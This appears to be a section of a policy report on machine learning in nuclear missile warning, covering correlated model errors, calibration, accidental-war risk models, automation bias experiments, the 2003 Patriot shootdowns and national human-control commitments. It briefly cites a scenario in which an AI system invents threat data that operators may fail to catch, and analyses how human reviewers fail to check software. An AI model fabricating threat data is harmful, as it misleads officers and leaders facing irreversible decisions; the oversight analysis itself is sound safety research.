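A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has concluded from operating experience that such failures are a significant reason why reactor safety systems are unavailable, since they can defeat built-in redundancy. Infrared satellites and radars share few physical faults, but software that processes their data can introduce shared ones.

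When a single fusion model processes satellite and radar data, the two sensors may no longer provide independent evidence of an attack. If the model has learned that a radar track usually follows a bright plume, it may classify faint radar noise as a track when the satellite detects a plume. The display would then show an attack confirmed by both sensors, even though the radar result depended on the satellite data. A fault in the model's code or missile library would also affect the result, whatever the sensors had detected.

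Separate models can share a mistake too, if developers train them on the same simulations. For example, a space rocket might break up soon after launch. The satellite would detect several hot fragments, and the radar would track many objects on falling paths. If the simulator never produced a break-up, the infrared model and the radar model may both classify the fragments as a salvo of missiles. Both sensors would be working correctly, but their agreement would show only that something was there.

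Researchers have measured this effect in other fields. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of model on the same data. When the models predicted house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. On images, models with similar designs made similar mistakes, but networks built specifically for images shared few errors with other kinds of model. Varying the design may therefore reduce shared errors, although the researchers used only 2,000 training images per collection and did not try to maximise accuracy.

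Language models are less reassuring because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading two warning tools could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

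Additional copies of one model add very little independent evidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the paper reports that a market of ten was no more accurate than one agent alone. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), rerunning an algorithm on the same sample does little to reduce shared errors, and reducing them requires more data.

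Correlated errors do not prove that training is to blame, because some questions are hard and good models tend to fail on the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave. The cause matters to an engineer choosing a repair but not to an officer reading two alerts, since either way the second alert adds less evidence than its own error rate suggests.

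### Counting context twice

An officer can also count the same context twice. Suppose a fusion model uses intelligence about a crisis along with the sensor data, raises its prior probability of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, and reports a 50 per cent chance of attack. An officer who knows about the crisis but doesn't know that the model has already included it may treat the 50 per cent as a sensor reading and adjust it upwards. If the officer raises the odds another thousandfold, the estimate becomes 99.9 per cent. The officer would then be as sure as if a second, fully independent sensor had reported an attack, despite having no new evidence.

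Professionals make this kind of error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, patient information, or both. The radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent, although both drew partly on the same evidence. They also gave the AI too little weight, which would partly offset the double counting. On average, patient information improved their performance but the AI's predictions did not.

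A display could reduce the problem by showing the likelihood ratio for the sensor data separately from the final probability. The officer would then apply the political judgement once. This works only if the model keeps sensor data and intelligence separate internally, which a network trained on both together may not do.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier's designers choose how high its score must be to trigger an alert. Suppose the scores of harmless events follow a bell curve, the scores of attacks follow another centred 6.18 standard deviations higher, and the threshold is halfway between the two centres. These assumptions reproduce the error rates in the example. The other rows of the table show the effect of moving the threshold.

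| Threshold | False alerts | Attacks missed | Chance that an alert in calm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 a year | 0.006% | 0.01% |
| Halfway | 1 a year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Higher | 1 in 10 years | 0.7% | 1% |
| Highest | 1 in 100 years | 2.8% | 9% |

Marsh wrote that nobody can lower the probability of either false positives or false negatives without raising the other. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI could reduce both. Marsh's claim holds for moving the alert threshold, but a better classifier could reduce both errors by moving the curves for attack and no attack further apart. If the gap between them grew to 7 standard deviations, a halfway threshold would cut both error rates to about 0.02 per cent. Even then, a single alert in a calm period would be real less than 1 per cent of the time.

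A single confidence score needs different thresholds at different steps, because the right threshold depends on the action the alert would trigger. If p is the probability of an attack, acting is worthwhile when p times the harm from missing an attack exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from acting on a false alarm. A 0.1 per cent chance of attack may well justify telephoning a radar site, but it could not justify a launch.

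Officers can also wait. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) modelled an analyst who sees signs of an attack in preparation and must either alert a leader or wait for more information. That information may be independent of the first signs or correlated with them. Waiting for a correlated signal takes time and resolves less of the analyst's uncertainty than waiting for an independent one.

### Calibration for an event that has never happened

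Engineers would need many real attacks to test directly whether a 90 per cent attack score is right nine times in ten. They can measure false positives much better than false negatives. If the example system handled 3,000 harmless events, about as many as it would encounter in three years, without a false alert, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.1 per cent. They would need about 3,000 attacks, all detected, to show that it missed fewer than 0.1 per cent of attacks, and only a simulator could supply that many.

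It is no easier to establish independence by waiting for false alarms to accumulate. The first sensor in the example produces one false alarm a year. Engineers would need to see 29 in a row that the second sensor did not repeat, which would take 29 years, to be 95 per cent confident that it repeats fewer than one in ten. They can search for shared code, clocks and training data more quickly, but they would miss any shared cause of false alarms that nobody has thought of.

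A score also depends on the mix of examples in the training data. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events to give it enough attacks to learn from. Unless they correct for this, the model in effect starts from a prior of 50 per cent. The alert with a likelihood ratio of 999 would then receive a score of 99.9 per cent, although the probability of an attack in the calm example is 0.1 per cent. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who receives an opaque model's estimate of a 94 per cent probability of a launch. If that model had the same built-in prior, the probability of a launch in the calm example would be about one in 64,000.

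Correcting the score requires the real prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, and warns that the figures may be fuzzy because little evidence supports them. If experts could narrow the prior only to between one in ten million and one in 100,000, the probability of an attack after two independent alerts could be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent.

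### Models of accidental war from false alarms

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Marsh objected that two early attempts left out the officers who check the data. Bernard Bereanu had assumed that US and Soviet warning and launch systems were linked, so that an alarm in one would automatically set off the rest. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that a country would retaliate whenever it failed to resolve an alarm in time.

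Marsh's model assumes that serious false alarms arrive at random and independently, at a rate of one a year, estimated from the six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980. If the United States fired on a warning from one kind of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year, and could be longer because the alarm would have to last and the president would have to choose to fire. If it required warnings from both kinds, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes to launch. Since 27 minutes is about 0.00005 of a year, the expected wait would rise to 19,467 years.

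That reassuring figure depends almost entirely on the two kinds of sensor producing false alarms independently. If one in 1,000 of Marsh's annual alarms had a cause that affected both kinds, a double alarm would occur about once in 1,000 years, and if one in ten did, about once a decade.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They used NORAD's figures and assumed launch on warning. They did not estimate how often such crises happen.

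Barrett and colleagues added that step in 2013. They assumed that Russia's warning system works much like America's, that false alarms still occur at the rates of 1977 to 1983, and that the yearly chance of a major crisis is most likely 2 per cent. They estimated that the probability of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war averages 2 per cent a year, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The average falls to 1 per cent if leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times.

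The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm, since no leader ever has. In a separate *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis this probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. For calm periods they rely on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and get an average of one in three. They accept that some inputs are probably too high, but note that the model also omits many ways warning could fail.

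The historical record cannot settle how large the annual risk is. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out only annual risks above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the risk were a constant 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of going 37 years without one.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because officers would have longer to resolve an alarm. Reducing false alarms helps less than one might expect, because with fewer past alarms that officers stopped before they reached the president, there is less evidence that officers would stop the next one. This is partly a statistical artefact, though crews who seldom meet false alarms might also get less practice at recognising them.

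Broader estimates are similar. Hellman puts the chance that nuclear deterrence fails, from any cause, at around 1 per cent a year. He studies partial failures, just as engineers could have foreseen the Concorde crash of 2000 from the airliner's record of burst tyres and punctured fuel tanks. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years above 50 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly. It counts accident or misperception as one of three routes to war.

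This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models share inputs. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's result as a check on their own, but their estimate of how often crises occur also comes from Hellman. Their false-alarm rates come from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues, who relied on NORAD's figures from the same period. An error in any of these inputs would affect several models at once, much as a shared fault affects two sensors.

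None of these models includes machine learning. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose adding it with an event tree, a diagram used to calculate the chance of successive failures, and using the result to enforce a numerical limit on launch risk. In their example, an AI system invents threat data, which other systems may correct or an operator may check against the source. The risk is the chance that every safeguard fails. They concede that states may find such risks impossible to quantify with confidence. If two safeguards each missed one error in 100 independently, one in 10,000 would get through both. But if the source the operator checked had already passed through the same faulty software as the automatic check, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

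## What a human reviewer can check in the time available

A human safeguard works only if the person can discover that the software is wrong. Three people in the US warning chain might catch such an error: the operator at a sensor site, the officer who states the warning centre's confidence, and the leader who receives the assessment. The times in the table come from Blair's schedule, with Lewis's lower estimate for the leader. No public source gives a time limit for the operator alone.

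| Reviewer | Evidence in view | What they can question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Detections and tracks from one sensor; the state of the equipment | Whether the sensor is working and the track looks real | Part of the warning teams' three minutes |
| Officer who states confidence | Merged tracks, site reports, intelligence | Whether the sites confirm the display and the sensors agree | About three minutes |
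| Leader | A spoken briefing of about a minute | How sure the officers are, and what else could explain the data | Two to seven minutes |

The operator is best placed to catch a bad detection because the infrared image or radar echo is still available. But one sensor's data cannot show whether other sensors agree.

The officer sees more sources in less detail. With three minutes to assess a display of 200 missiles, the officer has less than a second for each, and can only judge whether the attack as a whole makes sense and telephone a few sites. Those two checks exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but software shared between the sites would weaken both.

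A president who hears a briefing of about 150 words cannot examine a track. The president can usefully ask whether radar has confirmed the launch, whether any officer disagrees and whether a test could explain it. The answers come from the officers who prepared the briefing, or from the software they relied on.

### Experiments with wrong advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. They then usually received a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, from what was described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

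People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI encourages too much faith in it. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

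Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets adopted its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, whereas testing made little difference to civilians.

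Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the other group, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Their other main finding is less secure. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than over-trust. But the number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 per cent probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

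In an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave 113 people five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had 105 seconds to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but two of the three groups received an AI assessment that put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

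About 31 per cent of the participants who had seen the AI succeed four times launched an attack, compared with 9 per cent of those who had no AI and 9 per cent of those who had seen it fail once. These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so the main result is a difference of about eight people. Tao also did not test advice from a human expert, which might have been just as persuasive.

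Software's good record can weaken the human check on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people accept more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a classifier makes ten serious errors a year and its operators catch eight, so two get through. If an upgrade cuts the errors to five but the operators trust it more and catch only half, an average of two and a half get through. If the review's finding holds, crews should see their software fail during training.

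### Checking text, explanations and scores

An error in a written summary can be harder to find than a misidentified aircraft. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating such advice critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, which is about four times as long as a warning team gets to assess an entire attack.

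A model's explanations do not reliably help a reviewer judge whether its answers are right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

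These experiments favour provenance displays over explanations, since an explanation may repeat the model's mistake. But if opening each source takes 20 seconds, an officer who does nothing else can open only nine in three minutes.

Showing people a model's confidence scores does not always make their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people use a model to predict strangers' incomes. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when it was likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate, apparently because they knew little that the model did not. A score should therefore help an officer with a separate radar feed more than a president who has only the briefing.

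In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In one design, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A sensor operator could likewise record a judgement before the classifier's label appeared, which would take a few extra seconds.

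### How far the experiments apply to trained crews

Warning crews should be harder to mislead than volunteers who have just learned a task, because they deal with false detections on every shift and have procedures for checking them. Tao adds that people may think harder when the stakes are real, but that stress, thousands of indicators and years of good experience with a system could also make them more dependent on it.

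Professional training has not prevented automation bias in other fields. For *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. They gave the pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that such a message would not be enough on its own. Two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

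The laboratory percentages are not error rates for missile-warning crews. The conditions that raise or lower trust probably apply better to those crews, since a system's good record and hard-to-check output would affect officers too. The experiments also provide little evidence about missed attacks, because Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people do when a system fails to raise an alert, which is how a false negative would look to an officer.

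### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained crews operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft after the system misclassified them, killing three people.

On 22 March, Patriot software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment, which should have identified it as an ally, had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

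Commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before they fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes that this safeguard failed on 2 April after radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units below were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

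| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | Broad criteria for identifying missiles; failed friend-or-foe signal | False track from radar interference |
| Doctrine and organisation | Rules that allowed fast self-defence; a battery cut off from the wider network | A "ready" order that also released automatic fire |
| Operator trust | The crew accepted the missile label | The crews accepted the false track |

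The second case is especially relevant to human-control rules because a human was in the loop. The launcher could not fire until a person changed its status, but the officer who ordered the change either did not know or did not remember what it would do.

Neither crew simply ignored its instructions. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Hawley thinks the officer in the F/A-18 case did not deserve the proposed reprimand, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

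The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this training and the largely automatic operating method suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so even a very low rate of misclassification could kill friendly crews. Patriot did its main task well, engaging all nine missiles and stopping at least eight. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

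Some of the skills needed for that control had already faded. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley recalls a general asking how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poor at supervising automation for long periods, and that in practice "positive human control" may require little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

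Like a Patriot crew, a nuclear warning officer may have to recognise a rare software error within a minute or two, after thousands of uneventful hours. However, the officer has more colleagues to consult and does not fire a weapon.

### Distrust and dismissed warnings

The Patriot case also shows how quickly trust can turn into distrust. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

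People also learn to ignore unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. In missile warning, about 240 false tracks might remain for every real event even after Northrop's filter. An operator who called every track false would be right 99.6 per cent of the time but would miss every real event.

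Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts about aircraft flying too close together. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They were watching the aircraft themselves and had often begun to act before the alert sounded. Separate sensor feeds could similarly help warning officers avoid trusting alerts too much or too little.

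Human judgement without automation is also unreliable. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a crew rejecting a correct computer identification. The Navy's inquiry suggests the crew more likely misread the data under stress, since the ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In Tao's experiment, 9 per cent of the people without AI advice launched a nuclear strike on weak evidence. Petrov judged correctly in 1983, but that is only one case, and by his own account he was far from sure.

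### Does AI buy time?

On Blair's schedule for an ICBM attack, faster analysis could give leaders longer to think, as supporters of AI in warning hope, but it would not bring independent confirmation from radar any sooner. If software cut the warning teams' work from three minutes to one, the president's briefing would end at minute 8 instead of minute 10, leaving up to nine minutes to decide instead of seven. Both extra minutes would come before radar could detect the missiles, at about minute 10. They might allow the defence secretary to join the call.

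Two minutes would matter more in a submarine attack, which leaves far less time. Earlier detection could add more time against a dim or low-flying missile that current sensors find late than against an ordinary ballistic missile, which satellites already detect about a minute after launch.

Leaders would benefit only if officers did not use the saved time to demand a faster answer, and the precedent from targeting is discouraging. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, the Maven system gave US commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short period. So at least some of the time saved went into striking faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

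Nuclear warning differs in that the flight time of the attacker's missiles sets the final deadline. Officers could still come under pressure to report before then. If a screen shows "attack, 94 per cent" within five seconds, an officer who wants three minutes to telephone radar sites has to justify the delay. No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning teams would use faster software to deliberate longer or to report sooner.

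### Too much information

More analysis can also overwhelm the people it is meant to help. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues that AI could deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. Some of this material would be false, but accurate information could mislead too. In the article's example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of attack.

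They add that people grasp large numbers of deaths poorly, which they call psychic numbing. They cite a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but 40 per cent favoured one strike or the other.

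The survey shows that accurate casualty figures don't guarantee a proportionate response, and that the options offered affect the choice. It didn't test AI or information overload, and the participants were members of the public who were not judging a missile alarm. Slovic and Lin's claim about AI is therefore a plausible extrapolation from the survey.

AI could reduce overload as well as cause it. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read about 750 words in three minutes, so someone or something has to select the material. A good summary would help, but the officer could check what it left out only by reading the material it was meant to replace.

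The order and choice of options matter most at the president's briefing. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* proposes listing "pause and verify" alongside the strike options and supporting it with checklists and deliberate delays. A pause of two or three minutes after the briefing could allow the first radar reports to arrive in an ICBM attack, but it could use up all the remaining time in an attack from a nearby submarine.

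## What existing commitments say, and which steps they cover

Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in who must be involved. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use requires only the leader, while one that covers the actions informing that decision also requires the officers who assess the attack, and perhaps the operators at the sensor sites. These promises appear in policy papers, joint declarations, a clause of a US defence act and a UN General Assembly resolution, but not in any treaty. Most are only a sentence or two long, so a single word can determine whether software may assess an attack without human involvement.

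### "Informing and executing"

The national commitments with the broadest wording date from 2022. That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. In October, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, reproduces both passages and many of the later statements.

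The word "informing" extends the promise to steps in the warning chain before the president's decision. An officer who states high confidence in an attack informs that decision, as does the officer who gives the briefing. A program that discards false tracks at a ground station informs it less directly, and whether the promise covers that program depends on the word "critical", which neither text defines. If an action is critical whenever an error in it could change the decision, the promise covers much of the sensor processing. If only the last actions before the decision are critical, it covers the formal assessment and the briefing but little else.

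Britain and France may also have promised less than the United States did, because "control and involvement" might be satisfied by a human on the loop, who only supervises. The joint paper also never states that a human makes the "sovereign decision", presumably because this was taken for granted. Britain had already covered that point in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, promising "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

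The Trump administration kept the word "informing" in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which promised that a human would "in all cases" remain in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, but the report omits that policy's phrase "all actions critical to". Without the word "critical", the promise no longer excludes minor steps, but the loss of "all actions" means it no longer clearly requires a person at each step. An officer who reads out a machine-written briefing might be enough. One sentence in a conference report is weak evidence that the administration intended either change.

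Other countries have adopted the 2022 formula. In September 2024, a Seoul summit on responsible military AI produced a Blueprint for Action that called human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The Future of Life Institute (2025) counts 60 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France but not Russia or China. Pakistan also endorsed it.

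People tend to narrow the commitment when they repeat it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the promise that the three Western powers had made. *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, in The News International, described it as a promise that only humans would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons. A government that made only that promise would have committed to less than Washington had.

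### "The decision to use nuclear weapons"

China answered in roughly those terms on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers none of the steps before the decision, so a briefing written entirely by software would be consistent with it. In a white paper on arms control a year later, China added that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. That covers the missiles, but it covers a radar or an assessment centre only if China counts those as weapons systems.

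India's promise is also about decisions. Its delegate told the UN First Committee in 2025 that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons (*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*). In February 2026 the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". According to Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, this statement and the UN's resolution on the subject share the conviction that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decision-making. Misri's wording is slightly broader than the delegate's, because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include raising their readiness. Officers may do this on a warning, before anyone considers firing, as US bomber crews did in June 1980.

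Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. It has also endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so it has accepted both the narrow and the wide wording.

Russia's position is the hardest to apply to any particular step. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia states (in an unofficial translation) that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The "field" might include early warning, but the statement could still be true if people made only the final decision and machines ran the rest of the process. In separate comments to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international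 agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

The Arms Control Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea.

### US rules and law

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for national-security agencies' use of AI, including a list of prohibited uses. One entry made the posture review's promise a rule by barring agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Another barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The second rule might have applied to the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026, but the analyst also used human-supplied information about the cargo, so the report may not have been based "solely" on AI.

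It is unclear whether the framework was still in force by then. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had led to the framework, and ordered a review of the policies agencies had adopted under it. The 2026 report to the NPT conference is therefore the better guide to current policy. A president can change either policy without Congress.

The U.S. Congress has legislated on the subject once, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2024. The first of the section's two parts is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that creates no duties. In it, Congress welcomes AI as a way "to strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". That wording is about making the networks secure, and would fit software that detects an intruder in a warning network. Congress neither endorsed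 nor ruled out software that decides whether a track is a missile.

The second part is a statement of policy. It holds that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards in any of these ways:

- through the functioning of weapons systems
- through the validation of communications from command authorities
- by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

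Everything on the list concerns the weapons or the steps after the president decides. Communications "from command authorities" are outgoing orders, which excludes incoming warnings, and the word "informing" does not appear. A launch would be consistent with the section if a president ordered it based on an assessment that software alone had produced and missile crews then turned their keys. The section also contains no penalty, reporting duty or means of enforcement. AGORA, a database of AI laws that hosts the text, summarises it as protecting "human decision-making with respect to the use of nuclear weapons", which is broader than what Congress enacted.

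### Would the HALO Act treat a warning system as a weapon system?

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would put the word "informing" into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

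Most of the bill regulates weapons. Its design and safety rules apply to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system that uses AI to propose, rank or attack "targets or courses of action in support of use of force decisions". On its own, that phrase could describe software that characterizes an attack and presents response options. The bill also defines an autonomous weapon system broadly, since the system need only "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. A classifier that labels an object as an incoming missile arguably identifies a target.

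But the system must first be a weapon system, which the bill does not define. In ordinary usage, a satellite, a radar or a track classifier is not one. The military uses the term more loosely, and the US Air Force manages its part of NC3 as a designated weapon system, the AN/USQ-225, although much of it is radios and terminals. That label helps the service organise maintenance and budgets, but it would be a weak basis for applying Schiff's rules to missile warning.

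Even if a lawyer won that argument, warning systems would probably qualify for one of the bill's exceptions. The main rules would not apply to:

- unarmed platforms, whether or not anyone is aboard, which would take in a warning satellite
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems
- systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets

The last exception might fit a track classifier, but it would be harder to apply to software that also estimates the attacker's aims or suggests a response.

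The nuclear clause is in a different part of the bill, section 7, which covers any AI that the Pentagon designs, buys or uses, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It would prohibit using such AI with the intent, purpose or outcome of "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" when an action is critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The section applies to all the department's activities, explicitly including intelligence analysis. On this language alone, the bill would cover attack assessment.

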